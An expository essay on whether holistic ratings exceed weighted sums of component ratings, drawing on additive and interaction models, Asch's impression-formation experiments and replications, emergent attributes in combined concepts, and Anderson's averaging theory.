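# Do overall judgements contain more than their component ratings? Impression formation, multimodal cues and automated scoring

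## What it means for an overall rating to exceed its components

An overall rating is one score for a whole performance, person or object, such as a teacher's grade for an essay or an interviewer's score for a job candidate. Often the same people also give component ratings, which are separate scores for particular aspects, such as the essay's clarity or the candidate's eye contact. Language testers call the two practices holistic and analytic scoring. In *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?*, a study of essays by second-language learners, Bannò, Vydana and colleagues (2024) explain that the practices rest on different assumptions about proficiency. Holistic scoring treats proficiency as one thing that fits on one scale, which implies that its aspects develop together. Analytic scoring allows for a learner who has a large vocabulary but poor grammar.

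Some researchers hold that an overall rating has "emergent" qualities that no weighted sum of the component ratings reproduces. Others hold that a weighted sum captures nearly everything reliable or useful in the overall rating.

In *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback*, Suen and Hung (2026) had experts rate recorded online lecturers from 1 to 5 on six aspects (topic, content, clarity, voice, eye contact and nonverbal expressiveness) and on the presentation overall. They write that the overall rating "may include emergent qualities" beyond the six. Suppose a lecturer gets a 4 on every aspect. An overall rating of 4 would give the lecturer no new information. If the overall rating is 5, the extra point might be information about the presentation, or it might only reflect the expert's mood.

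A cue is an observable piece of information that a judge can use, such as a smile, a pause or a word. Modalities are the channels that carry cues, such as face, voice and words. Component ratings summarise cues. An expert who gives eye contact a 3 has reduced many glances to one number and lost much of the detail. An overall rating can therefore depend on cues that no component rating preserves.

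The simplest account of how components make up an overall rating is the additive model, in which each component contributes a fixed amount whatever the other components are:

overall rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Here x₁ to x₆ are the component ratings, and the b's are numbers an analyst chooses to bring the sum as close as possible to the overall ratings. The residual is the part of the overall rating that the sum does not reproduce. A residual can come from an interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the level of another.

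### Good words, good delivery

Shrink the presentation to two components, words and delivery, each either poor or good. A judge gives the four possible presentations these overall ratings:

| | Poor delivery | Good delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor words** | 1 | 2 |
| **Good words** | 2 | 5 |

The four ratings average 2.5. Presentations with good words average 3.5 and those with poor words average 1.5, so good words are worth one point above the mean and poor words one point below it. The arithmetic for delivery is identical. The additive prediction for each presentation is the mean plus its two adjustments:

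| Presentation | Judge's rating | Additive prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor words, poor delivery | 1 | 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Poor words, good delivery | 2 | 2.5 − 1 + 1 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Good words, poor delivery | 2 | 2.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Good words, good delivery | 5 | 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 | +0.5 |

No other additive model has a smaller sum of squared errors. The judge's ratings lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 points from their mean, and the squares of these distances sum to 9. The squared residuals sum to 1, so the additive model explains 8/9 of the variance, about 89%, even though one of its predictions is below the bottom of the scale.

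The missing ninth is the interaction between words and delivery. Good delivery raises the rating by one point when the words are poor and by three points when they are good. A fixed contribution for delivery has to be the average, two points, which is too much for poor words and too little for good ones.

The ninth of the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained looks more important when the same table is written as a formula. Let w and d equal 1 for good words and good delivery and 0 for poor. The overall rating is then exactly 1 + w + d + 2wd, and the 2-point bonus for having both is as large as the separate contributions of words and delivery put together. Both descriptions are correct. The additive model fits well because it assigns half of the bonus to each component, even though the bonus depends on having both. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence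 that a judge adds the components.

However, the interaction disappears if we relabel the judge's ratings of 1, 2 and 5 as 0, 1 and 2. Every presentation keeps its rank, but the ratings in the table become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so good words and good delivery each add one point.

This is legitimate because we don't know that the step from 2 to 5 is three times as large in the judge's mind as the step from 1 to 2. A judge turns an inner impression into a number on the form by a rule called a response function. This judge may simply add, arrive at impressions of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and reserve the 5 for anything really good. Letter grades are a standard example of an ordinal scale, where only the order carries information. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) show in *Discourse on measurement* how effects that add up in an underlying attribute can turn into an interaction in the observed scores.

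Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with the psychologist Geoff Loftus's example of a car journey. Over 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The same two changes are equal when measured in speed but unequal when measured in time.

Some interactions remain under any relabelling that preserves the order of the ratings. Suppose the judge had given poor words with poor delivery a 3. Good delivery would then lower the rating of poor words from 3 to 2, since polished delivery of empty content can be irritating, and raise the rating of good words from 2 to 5. No order-preserving relabelling can turn that drop into a rise, so no additive model fits on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions nonremovable, and the kind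 in the original table removable. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table (one for each component and one for their interaction) could always be a product of the scale. In the original table, words and delivery each move the rating one point either side of the mean and the interaction moves it half a point, so the interaction could be a product of the scale. In the altered table, the interaction is the largest of the three effects.

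The scale can also hide an interaction. Judges who avoid extreme marks may flatten a real bonus for combining good words with good delivery, and their ratings will look additive when their impressions are not. Sometimes the ratings themselves matter. If a university pays lecturers by the rating point, an interaction in the ratings affects their pay, whatever the judges' impressions were.

### Five things "emergent" can mean

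An interaction is the mildest way for an overall rating to exceed its components. The judge in the example rewards a combination, and no one could work out the reward from either component alone. Yet a short formula using only the two components reproduces the judge's ratings exactly. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, defends this modest use of the word "emergent": a property of a whole is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Emergence of this sort is compatible with reduction, comes in degrees, and depends on how the whole is divided into parts. Interactions refute the additive model, but the overall rating can still be analysed in terms of its components.

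A component's meaning may also depend on the other components. A three-second pause looks like poise in a fluent speaker but like forgetting what comes next in a halting one. Solomon Asch based a theory of impressions on this idea in the 1940s, arguing that people understand each of a person's traits in the light of the others. Whether the change in meaning leaves a residual depends on how the components are rated. If one group of raters scores the pause from a short clip and another group judges the whole talk, a sum of the clip scores will not fully match the overall rating. But an expert who scores pausing while watching the whole talk has already taken the change into account, and a plain sum may then fit perfectly. Change of meaning is therefore a reason not to fix the value of each part in advance, but an overall rating can still be analysed into components that judges have rated in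 context.

An overall rating can also reflect qualities that the whole suggests and no component has. Warm words in a flat voice can come across as sarcasm, although someone reading the transcript would find none and someone who could not make out the words would hear only boredom. Even in this sense, which seems the hardest to analyse, the overall rating must be some function of the cues and their arrangement, so long as the judge is consistent and has only the recording to go on. For the rating to be strictly irreducible, the same judge would have to give reliably different overall ratings to two recordings that matched in every cue and in how the cues fit together, but such recordings would be copies of each other.

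A sceptic about analysis can still say that the function is too complicated for anyone to write down, or that judges reach it through a quality, such as sarcasm, that they notice easily but nobody thought to list. This may well be right in practice. An analyst can sometimes answer the objection by asking raters to score sarcasm directly, which makes it another component.

A residual can also arise because the list of components leaves something out. In Suen and Hung's scoring guide, an overall rating of 1 means "major weaknesses across dimensions", which refers to the components. An overall rating of 5 means a presentation that is "coherent, polished, and impactful". The clarity rating covers some of the coherence, but none of the six components names polish or impact. An expert who follows the guide exactly could therefore easily produce a residual among the best presentations, and the remedy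 would be a longer list. Good looks and good lighting are also missing from the list, and an expert's overall rating can reflect those too, which is less flattering to the expert.

Finally, the judge may be inconsistent, and give the same recording a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Friday. Pedersen and colleagues point out that calling this difference an error assumes there is one correct value. When two measurements of a table leg differ, people blame the measuring because they presume that the leg has one length. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* today and *b* to *a* tomorrow may have made a mistake or may have changed their mind. Inconsistency in ratings is usually measured by reliability, the share of the variance that would recur if comparable raters judged again. Suen and Hung report reliabilities between .78 and .89, so roughly 11% to 22% of the variance in their experts' averaged ratings would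 not recur. They also report a correlation of .85 between the overall rating and the component ratings, which when squared gives 72% shared variance. Rater disagreement could account for much of the remaining 28%. Inconsistency is not evidence against analysing judgements into parts, because a theory of the whole could not predict it either.

### Is there a residual, and does it track anything?

Whether the overall rating contains a residual is a separate question from whether that residual tracks anything real. Anyone who has both kinds of rating can begin checking for a residual with arithmetic like that above. Finding out whether it tracks anything takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as how much viewers learned from the lecture or how well the candidate later did the job.

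Reliability does not show whether the residual reflects the quality of the presentations. If every expert marks down speakers with a regional accent, and no component covers accent, the residual will be stable and will recur with a new panel that shares the prejudice. Yet it will have nothing to do with how good the presentations are. The residual could be exactly the same size if the experts were instead responding to a well-built storyline, which the components also omit, and viewers remembered more from lectures that have one.

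The absence of a residual also doesn't prove that an overall judgement contains nothing beyond its components. An expert might form an overall impression first and then choose six component scores to match. The sum of the components would then fit the overall rating closely because the components were derived from that impression. Psychologists call the influence of an overall impression on separate ratings the halo effect, and Bannò and colleagues list it among the reasons analytic scores can be redundant.

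A well-known claim in ethics resembles this one but concerns value itself rather than how judges rate. G. E. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called wholes for which the two differ "organic". Moore's example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object alone has little or no value and awareness as such often has little, but together they have a great deal. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the more everyday example of whether the value of a life is just the sum of the values of its days. Because Moore's principle is about how much value there is, regardless of who judges it, ratings cannot confirm or refute it. Moore also denied that a part's value changes when it is combined with other parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's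 *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses this view as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts on their own and c belongs to the whole as a whole. A rival view lets the value of a part itself rise, say from a to a + c, and can always reach the same total. The judge's 5 can likewise be read as including a bonus for the combination, or as giving delivery more weight when the words are good. Philosophers still dispute Moore's principle, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it. Whether Moore was right does not settle how judges rate, since a judge could simply add the components when the whole is worth more than their sum, or give a bonus when it is not.

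## How a component changes meaning in context and suggests new qualities

Moore held that a part keeps its own value in any whole. The psychologist Solomon Asch came to nearly the opposite conclusion about how people judge one another. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), he argued that a trait such as "calm" or "witty" does not bring a fixed meaning to an impression.

Asch read lists of traits aloud to college students, told them that each list belonged to one person, and asked them to describe that person in a few sentences. Asch reported that more than 1,000 students took part and that none of them answered with a list of synonyms. One student who heard "energetic, assured, talkative, cold, ironical, inquisitive, persuasive" guessed that the man had married someone useful to his plans.

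Asch set out three formulas for how people might form an impression of someone from their traits. The simplest is a sum, Impression = a + b + c + d + e, where each letter stands for a trait. The second adds a general impression to this sum, a feeling for or against the person that shifts the evaluation of every trait in the same direction (the halo effect). In the third, which Asch defended, people perceive the traits in relation to each other, and the general impression is their understanding of how the traits fit together.

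Near the end of the paper, Asch also considered whether traits change one another and the changed traits then add up. This would apply to an expert who scores a lecturer's pauses while watching the whole talk, since the sum of such scores could match the overall rating. Asch rejected the idea, arguing that how two traits affect each other depends on all the other traits.

### Warm and cold

In Experiment I, 90 students heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious". Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". After writing their sketches, the students went through a check list of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous, and picked the word in each pair that suited the person better. Some of the results were:

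| Word picked | "Warm" list | "Cold" list |
|---|---|---|
| Good-natured | 94% | 17% |
| Generous | 91% | 8% |
| Happy | 90% | 34% |
| Humorous | 77% | 13% |
| Imaginative | 51% | 19% |
| Good-looking | 77% | 69% |
| Reliable | 94% | 99% |
| Strong | 98% | 95% |
| Honest | 98% | 94% |

Asch used the bottom rows as evidence against the halo explanation. Under that explanation, a general good feeling about the warm person should have made that person seem more honest and reliable too, but it did not. Kelley (1950), who extended the warm–cold contrast to impressions of a real classroom instructor, made the same argument.

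The argument is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone picked "reliable", "strong" and "honest" for both people. A halo effect cannot raise a figure of 94% or more by much, and a choice between two words cannot show that the warm person seemed slightly more honest. The figures for "good-looking" could have differed more between the two people and hardly did, but many students skipped that pair. Better evidence for Asch comes from "important", a trait he had classed as unaffected. Psychology in Action's *The Significance of Impression Formation*, a blog post that applies modern significance tests to Asch's percentages, finds that students picked "important" reliably more often for the cold person (99%) than for the warm one (88%). A feeling in favour of the warm person could not have produced that difference.

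Experiment I also doesn't test whether an overall impression is the sum of what each word contributes. Its results would be the same if "warm" always added a great deal to a person's apparent generosity and nothing to their apparent honesty, whatever the other words were. A test would swap "warm" for "cold" in two different lists and check whether the swap has the same effect in both. Asch came close with an experiment in which students heard only the word "warm" or "cold". The differences were larger than with the full list. This is evidence against a plain sum, but it is what we would expect if people average the words, because the other six would dilute the effect of "warm" or "cold".

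In Experiment II, Asch left out the seventh word. As a group, the 56 students who heard the remaining six gave answers between those of the warm and cold groups, but hardly any of them had a neutral impression. Asch had added "warm–cold" to the end of the check list, and the 23 students who picked "warm" gave answers virtually identical to those of the students who had heard the word. The others leaned towards the cold pattern. Asch concluded that people cannot leave such a basic quality blank, so they infer it from whatever information they have.

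People infer a missing quality differently, so a group average can describe an impression that almost no one holds. However, Asch sorted the students by one answer on the same check list he used to compare them, so anyone inclined to pick the kinder word each time would have been placed in the "warm" subgroup. The experiment shows that people's inferences are related to one another, but it cannot show that warmth came first and shaped the others.

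### Two simpler explanations

In 1960 Julius Wishner offered an explanation of Asch's results that doesn't require traits to change meaning. He had students rate their instructors on Asch's traits and looked at which ratings were correlated. The check-list traits that people chose differently in Experiment I were mostly those that correlate with warmth in ordinary judgements of people. Someone who believes that warm people tend to be generous will infer "generous" from "warm", but will infer little about honesty if they believe it is unrelated to warmth. On this account, "warm" seemed central partly because Asch's check list contained many traits that correlate with it, so a different check list could make a different word central.

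In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan asked people to sort traits by which ones occur together in people they know. Two dimensions, social good–bad and intellectual good–bad, explained most of the correlations between traits. Asch's six shared words all concern ability and work, so "warm" or "cold" was the only social information on the list. Zanna and Hamilton later varied a social word in some lists and an intellectual word in others. Changing the social word mainly affected social inferences, and changing the intellectual word mainly affected intellectual ones.

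These explanations reduce the need for Asch's formula. They even account for some of the evidence Asch thought most telling. In Experiment IV, he put "warm" among "vain, shrewd, unscrupulous, shallow, envious", and students wrote that the person's warmth was insincere. A sum can produce a charming but insincere person if "warm" adds a little to the person's sincerity and "unscrupulous" subtracts more. But the sum does not produce one student's further inference that the man was warm only when it helped him win people over.

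Norman Anderson, the psychologist behind the averaging model, argued, unlike Asch, that trait meanings stay constant and that the general impression influences what people report about each trait. The two theories can produce the same numerical predictions, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Suppose people rate "calm" 5 and "cruel" 1 for likeableness on a seven-point scale when each word appears alone. In Anderson's account, a judge who hears that a person is calm and cruel averages the two values into an overall impression of 3. When the judge is then asked how likeable this person's calmness is, the overall impression influences the answer, which is 4, halfway between 5 and 3. By the same rule, the judge rates the person's cruelty 2, halfway between 1 and 3.

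For Asch, calmness in a cruel person really is worse than calmness in general. Suppose "calm" is rated 5 and "cruel" 1, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. "Calm" falls to 4, "cruel" rises to 2, and the average is still 3. Asch's theory and the theory that meanings stay constant therefore predict the same component ratings and the same overall rating. Anderson took the success of isolated trait ratings in predicting overall impressions as evidence for constant meanings, but in this example they would predict the overall impression perfectly even though both meanings had changed.

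### Can experiments decide between them?

In 1974 Hamilton and Zanna tried to avoid the problem by asking what a trait connotes. "Proud" can mean something close to "confident" or "conceited". People placed it nearer "confident" when the other traits were likeable and nearer "conceited" when they were dislikeable. Robert Wyer also published an attempt that year to separate changes of meaning from halo effects.

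A result like the one for "proud" is what Asch would expect, but a halo effect could also produce it. "Conceited" is less flattering than "confident", so a judge with a low opinion of the person would lean towards "conceited" even if the meaning of "proud" hadn't changed. Any experiment has this problem if its alternative readings differ in how flattering they are.

Asch's Experiment V also shows words changing meaning in context. One group heard "kind, wise, honest, calm, strong" and another heard "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm, strong", and both wrote synonyms. Only the first group offered "courageous" or "helpful" for "strong", and only the second offered "ruthless" or "overbearing". In other experiments, Asch asked whether a word had the same meaning in two lists. All 30 students in one group said that "witty" differed between a warm person and a cold one, but asking whether two things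 differ invites people to find a difference. A few students denied that some words changed meaning, including one who insisted that stubbornness "is the same in any language".

A change of meaning that makes the trait neither better nor worse would help, and Asch's last experiment comes closest to showing one. Students compared four helpful people: one quick and skilful, one quick and clumsy, one slow and skilful, and one slow and clumsy. Asked who most resembled the quick, skilful person, 87% chose the slow, skilful one. That figure alone proves little, because skill may count for more than speed. The written comments are harder to explain this way. Students thought that the skilful person was quick because of the skill, and that the clumsy person was clumsy because of the speed. They took slowness as a sign of care in the skilful person and of sluggishness in the clumsy one.

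Two students added that the clumsy helper would be better off slow. If overall ratings reflected this view, speed would raise the rating of a skilful helper and lower that of a clumsy one. A sum of component ratings could not reproduce this interaction, even if the scale were relabelled. Asch did not collect overall ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether they contain more than the component ratings.

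Research on concepts gives cleaner evidence that a word's meaning can shift with context even when liking plays no part. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, asked students which two of white, grey and black were most alike. For hair, 73% chose white and grey, which both come with age. For clouds, 57% chose grey and black, which both signal a storm. The students were not forming an impression of anyone, so a general impression cannot have influenced their answers. Only about 15 students judged each noun, but the choices varied with the noun in most of the 16 sets of adjectives. Trait words are adjectives too, so their meanings probably also shift with context.

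Still, this is an argument by analogy. The trait experiments are not enough to decide between Asch and Anderson, and both processes may well occur.

### What the replications tested

Many textbooks present Asch's work as proof that warmth matters more than competence when people judge each other. Nauts, Langner and colleagues (2014) tested this claim in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, a replication whose plan they registered before collecting data. They randomly assigned 1,023 people to one of seven of Asch's trait lists and asked them to describe the person, choose traits from the check-list, and rank the listed traits by importance.

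Most people who saw the "warm" list (55.3%) ranked "intelligent" as the most important trait. Only 19.5% ranked "warm" first, which is not far above the 14% expected by chance with seven traits. People were divided over "cold", which 30.0% ranked first and 29.2% ranked last. In their descriptions, people mentioned warmth and intelligence about equally often. In a sample of descriptions that a coder read closely, 54% of those written about the "warm" list did not mention warmth or coldness.

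FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists this study as a failed replication in its *Forming impressions of personality*. The listing is misleading as a verdict on Asch, who never claimed that warmth comes first. Nauts and colleagues point out that only 6 of 42 students in Asch's study ranked it first, exactly the number expected by chance.

Asch claimed that a trait's importance depends on the other traits listed with it, and the replication supports this. In the lists taken from Experiment IV, "warm" and "cold" ranked as the least important traits. But rankings are relative, so a trait with a fixed weight will rank high among weak traits and low among strong ones. The rankings therefore support Asch's description of when warmth matters, but they do not show that its weight has changed, let alone its meaning. Relying on them also assumes that people know which traits influenced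 them.

Change of meaning remains the least tested part of the theory. In their descriptions, people treated warmth as real kindness in some lists and as a tool of manipulation in others, which hints that its meaning changed. But the planned tests concerned the importance of warmth, and the analyses that compared change of meaning with halo were exploratory.

The effect of swapping the two words is reliable. McCarthy, Hartnett and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, gave the original lists to 1,069 people in eight samples, and people in every sample rated the warm person more favourably. In the largest sample, the mean ratings were about 3.7 for the warm person and 3.0 for the cold one on a five-point scale. Participants rated how sociable, generous, likeable and agreeable the person was, which are the traits that should change under Wishner's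 explanation. The team also told half the participants that the person had attended their university ten years earlier, on the theory that distance makes people take in a list as a whole. This should have widened the gap between warm and cold, but the estimated increase was only 0.10 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence is less clear on whether warmth has a special power. When Nauts and colleagues counted favourable and unfavourable words in the descriptions, replacing "warm" with "cold" made a marked difference, while replacing "polite" with "blunt" made none. However, in a Japanese replication of Asch's first and third experiments, Nakanishi and Midooka (2022) found that "polite" and "blunt" significantly changed impressions, as did "expressive" and "expressionless". Their samples were much smaller, at around 70 people per experiment.

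### Qualities that neither component has

Combining traits can change their meaning, and it can also suggest qualities that were not on the original list. Psychologists call an attribute emergent when people apply it to a combination but to neither of its components. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) describes a 1990 study in which Kunda, Miller and Claire asked people to describe a Harvard-educated carpenter. Participants explained how such a person might come about, for example by dropping out of college, losing faith in the business world, or wanting to make very fine furniture.

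How common emergent attributes are depends heavily on what people combine. Hampton had people rate 174 attributes for everyday categories and their overlaps, such as pets, birds and pets that are also birds. Only 3 attributes were emergent by the strict criterion, and most of the candidates came from memory. For example, people know that pet birds live in cages because they have seen some. For impossible objects, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit, Hampton counted roughly 170 emergent attributes and 220 inherited ones. One person said that a lampshade made from a book would catch fire, while another imagined it as fireproof.

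Surprisingly, personality traits, the material Asch himself used, did not suggest new qualities when combined in a 1990 study by Hampson, which Hampton reviews. Hampson paired traits such as "thorough" and "haphazard" and asked which behaviours were likely. Some behaviours that were likely for one of two conflicting traits were not likely for the pair, so the traits did interact. But no behaviour was likely for a pair and unlikely for both its traits.

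Combinations of social categories suggest far more new qualities. Hastie, Schroeder and Weber (1990), in *Creating complex social conjunction categories from simple categories*, asked students to rate typical members of simple and combined categories on 15 trait scales. They looked for combinations rated outside the range of their two components, as when a feminist bank teller seems more ambitious than either a feminist or a bank teller. According to Hampton, this happened in 23% of ratings for pairs that fit together and 33% for pairs that clash.

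These percentages should be interpreted cautiously. If a student rates both components 5, any rating of the combination other than 5 is outside the range, so a little inconsistency can produce one. A rating outside the range also rules out averaging the components but not adding them, because two mildly favourable components can add up to a strongly favourable whole.

Better evidence comes from studies that measure how much a weighted sum of component ratings leaves unexplained. In *Conjunctions of Social Categories Considered from Different Points of View*, Hampton, Dillane and colleagues (2010) had 96 people rate how well attributes suited each of two groups, such as socialists and stockbrokers, and people who belonged to both. The raters answered as they imagined a member of one of the two groups would. The researchers then predicted each combination's ratings from those of its two component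 groups.

For a rugby player who knits, the components accounted for practically all the reliable variance. For a socialist stockbroker, they accounted for 59% from the socialist's point of view and 16% from the stockbroker's. For an Oxford graduate who works in a factory, they did not significantly predict anything. Hampton and colleagues note that the components also explained less than 10% in some of Kunda's data.

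The average ratings of the combinations had a reliability of .88, so rater inconsistency cannot explain these gaps. The raters largely agreed about qualities that a weighted sum of the components missed. The emergent attributes of the Oxford-educated factory worker included "lazy" and "possible mental breakdown".

The most extreme failure of a sum in this literature concerns spoons. Medin and Shoben asked students how typical various spoons were, for instance how typical a wooden spoon is of large spoons. Higher numbers mean more typical:

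| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| **Wooden** | 7.14 | 2.44 |
| **Metal** | 4.68 | 7.44 |

The calculation used for the table of words and delivery also works here. Material shifts the rating by 0.64 either side of the mean, size by 0.49 and their interaction by 1.87, so the best additive model explains only about 15% of the variance among the four means. Being large makes a wooden spoon more typical and a metal spoon less typical, and no rescaling that keeps the ratings in order could make these effects additive. Medin and Shoben chose pairs of properties that they expected to be related, so the 15% doesn't show how well additive models perform in general. But 19 of their 20 nouns violated the rule that would hold if the properties were independent.

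### How people arrive at the extra qualities

The spoon ratings reverse because people know from cooking that wooden spoons are for stirring pots and small metal ones are for eating. This knowledge connects size to material, although neither property alone indicates what a spoon is for.

When the components describe a person, the knowledge that connects them is usually about causes. A Harvard degree and a carpenter's job seem to conflict, so the judge looks for an explanation, such as disillusionment with business. This explanation suggests new qualities, and the carpenter now seems idealistic or indifferent to money. In the study by Hastie and colleagues, some students reported that they inferred such qualities by remembering a similar person, others by applying a general rule about life, and others by imagining how the person would react to the situation.

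If emergent qualities come from explaining a conflict, they should be more common in surprising combinations and take time to form. Both predictions seem to be true. In *The composition of category conjunctions*, Hutter and Crisp (2005) found that people describing unfamiliar combinations relied less on the components and more on emergent attributes than people describing familiar ones. In *The dynamics of category conjunctions*, Hutter, Crisp and colleagues (2009) found that people described surprising combinations first with stereotypes of the components and later with emergent attributes.

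Causal reasoning may also explain why Hampson's trait pairs produced no new qualities. Hampton suggests that people treat traits as causes of behaviour, so they will invent a trait to explain an odd career but have no reason to invent a behaviour to explain an odd pair of traits.

Constraint satisfaction models turn this sort of reasoning into a computation. They represent each possible belief about a person as a node in a network, with positive links between beliefs that support each other and negative links between those that conflict. Activation passes back and forth along the links until it settles, and the beliefs left with high activation form the impression. *Explanatory Coherence in the Construction of Mental Models of Others* applies this approach to trait inferences, combining causal reasoning and impression formation in one model. Kunda and Thagard proposed a related model of how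 stereotypes and traits combine.

A network with two nodes is enough to show how a word can change its meaning. Let "warm" have two readings, sincere warmth and put-on warmth. The word sends 0.6 units of activation to the sincere reading, which is the usual one, and 0.3 to the put-on reading. Each reading also loses half of the other's activation, since they conflict. The network settles when both of these equations hold, with neither value allowed below zero:

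sincere = 0.6 − 0.5 × put-on

put-on = 0.3 − 0.5 × sincere

The solution is 0.6 for sincere and 0 for put-on. If we add "unscrupulous" to the description and it sends another 0.45 to the put-on reading, the second equation begins with 0.75 instead of 0.3, and the network settles at 0.3 for sincere and 0.6 for put-on. Put-on is now the stronger reading, although none of the links has changed.

Suppose that sincere warmth adds 2 points to an overall rating, feigned warmth subtracts 1, and the judge uses whichever interpretation is stronger. "Warm" could then raise one person's rating by 2 points and lower another's by 1. An additive model assigns the word a single value, so it would get at least one of these ratings wrong. An analyst who knew the network could predict both exactly.

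It is therefore debatable whether a quality is still emergent when background knowledge predicts it. In Wimsatt's modest sense it is, because it depends on how the components are organised. The put-on warmth is in neither "warm" nor "unscrupulous" alone. But analysis could, in principle, still identify everything the judge perceived. Asch might have disagreed, because he doubted that people apply learned rules about which traits go together and thought they grasp directly how one trait grows out of another. Yet he also reported that the same list of traits gave different impressions when it described a man and when it described a woman, and he attributed this to knowledge from past experience.

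Hampton uses a rule that the psychologist Lance Rips called "no peeking" to distinguish recalling an example from combining concepts to reach a new conclusion. Someone who says that pet birds talk is recalling an example, whereas working out that a pet skunk would need surgery takes reasoning from what one knows about skunks and living rooms. Both answers can be predicted, but only with the relevant knowledge. A formula that receives only a score for each concept, such as "pet" and "skunk", will miss both.

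A weighted sum of component ratings contains no knowledge of why a fluent speaker might pause or why an Oxford graduate might work in a factory, so it will leave a residual wherever judges use such knowledge. That knowledge may be wrong. Hampton and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as rugby players or as men who knit, and found that the two groups held opposing views of a man who does both, with a correlation of −.49 between their ratings. The two groups cannot both have been right about him, even though each group's components predicted its own ratings almost perfectly.

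## How component values are combined: adding, averaging and configural weighting

Asch and Anderson disagreed about whether a trait keeps its value when it appears with other traits. Either way, a judge who gives one overall rating has to combine several values into one number. Anderson spent decades studying how people do this and called the resulting work information integration theory.

### Values, weights and an initial impression

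In *Information Integration Theory*, Anderson (2016) divides a judgement into three steps. The judge first gives each piece of information a value that depends on the question (valuation). For example, "critical" may be a bad trait in a friend and a good one in a researcher. The judge then combines the values into one inner impression (integration) and uses the response function to turn that impression into a rating (response). An outsider sees only the traits and the rating, so an odd pattern in the ratings could come from any of the three steps.

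The most common rule for integration is averaging, according to Anderson, in *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory*. The formula is:

impression = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each s is the value of a piece of information, and each w is its weight, or importance. The initial impression, s₀, is what the judge would think of someone they knew nothing about, and w₀ is how strongly that impression resists new information.

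Values and weights are easy to confuse. In *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) gave people a used car's blue book price and an estimate from a friend who had examined the car, then asked them what it was worth. The friends differed in mechanical expertise. The friend's estimate is a value, and the friend's expertise should affect the weight that estimate gets.

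### Why mildly good news can lower a rating

An adding rule leaves out the division by the total weight, which changes its prediction when a judge learns something mildly good about an excellent person.

Suppose a judge rates people from 1 to 9 by averaging their traits with a neutral initial impression of 5, giving each a weight of 1. Someone with one excellent trait, worth 9, gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7. A second excellent trait raises the rating to (5 + 9 + 9)/3 = 7.7. But if the second trait is only mildly good, worth 6, the rating falls to (5 + 9 + 6)/3 = 6.7. A judge who adds would never lower a rating on hearing something good. The initial impression is needed because without it, one trait worth 9 and two traits worth 9 would both average 9, so the second trait would not change the rating.

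Anderson had people judge the statesmanship of US presidents from one or two biographical paragraphs. Adding a middling paragraph raised the judgement when the other paragraph was unfavourable and lowered it when the other was favourable. An adding model can't explain this, because a paragraph that contributed a fixed amount would shift both judgements in the same direction. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, Birnbaum (1974) agrees that tests of this kind favour averaging, although he is a critic of Anderson's simplest model. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* counts averaging as one of the two best-supported findings about human judgement.

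Averaging also dilutes each trait's effect as the judge learns more traits. With the numbers above, replacing a trait worth 1 with a trait worth 9 moves the rating from 3 to 7 if the judge knows nothing else, but by only one point if the judge knows six other traits. Asch's results for "warm" and "cold" presented alone fit this pattern. Birnbaum (1976) also found dilution in people's numerical predictions. A cue had less effect when there were more cues. It also had less effect when the other cue was more valid, as we would expect if more valid cues get a larger share of the total weight.

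Adding and averaging with fixed weights make identical predictions when every performance has the same components, because the total weight never changes. Suen and Hung's lecturers all had six component ratings, so a weighted sum would fit equally well under either rule. The distinction would matter if some lecturers kept their cameras off and had no rating for eye contact.

People sometimes add component values and sometimes average them. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants rated the economic status of sets of incomes. When the incomes belonged to one person or one family, the set with the larger sum got the higher rating. When the same incomes belonged to different members of a group, the set with the larger mean did. This is sensible, since a family can pool its money. But nobody can work out the combination rule from the component values alone, because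 it depends on what the judge takes them to be components of.

### Parallel lines

Anderson's main test of integration uses a factorial design, which pairs every level of one component with every level of the other. Suppose raters judge people who each have two traits, and we plot the ratings with the first trait along the horizontal axis and a separate line for each second trait. If raters add, or average with constant weights, replacing "humorless" with "good-natured" raises the rating by the same amount whatever the first trait is. The lines are then parallel, provided that equal steps in the impression produce equal steps in the rating (a linear response function).

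Anderson also takes parallel lines as support for both an additive rule and a linear scale. He admits that a non-additive rule and a nonlinear scale could cancel out exactly and so produce parallel lines, but writes that this possibility "no longer seems serious".

Parallel lines have appeared in many studies. In Anderson's 1962 study of trait adjectives, the ratings of most of the 12 participants were roughly parallel. In another study, schoolchildren and college students judged how naughty a child was for throwing a rock. The child had acted from malice, out of displaced feeling or by accident, and had done one of four degrees of harm. The lines were parallel at every age, so intent and harm seemed to contribute separately to blame.

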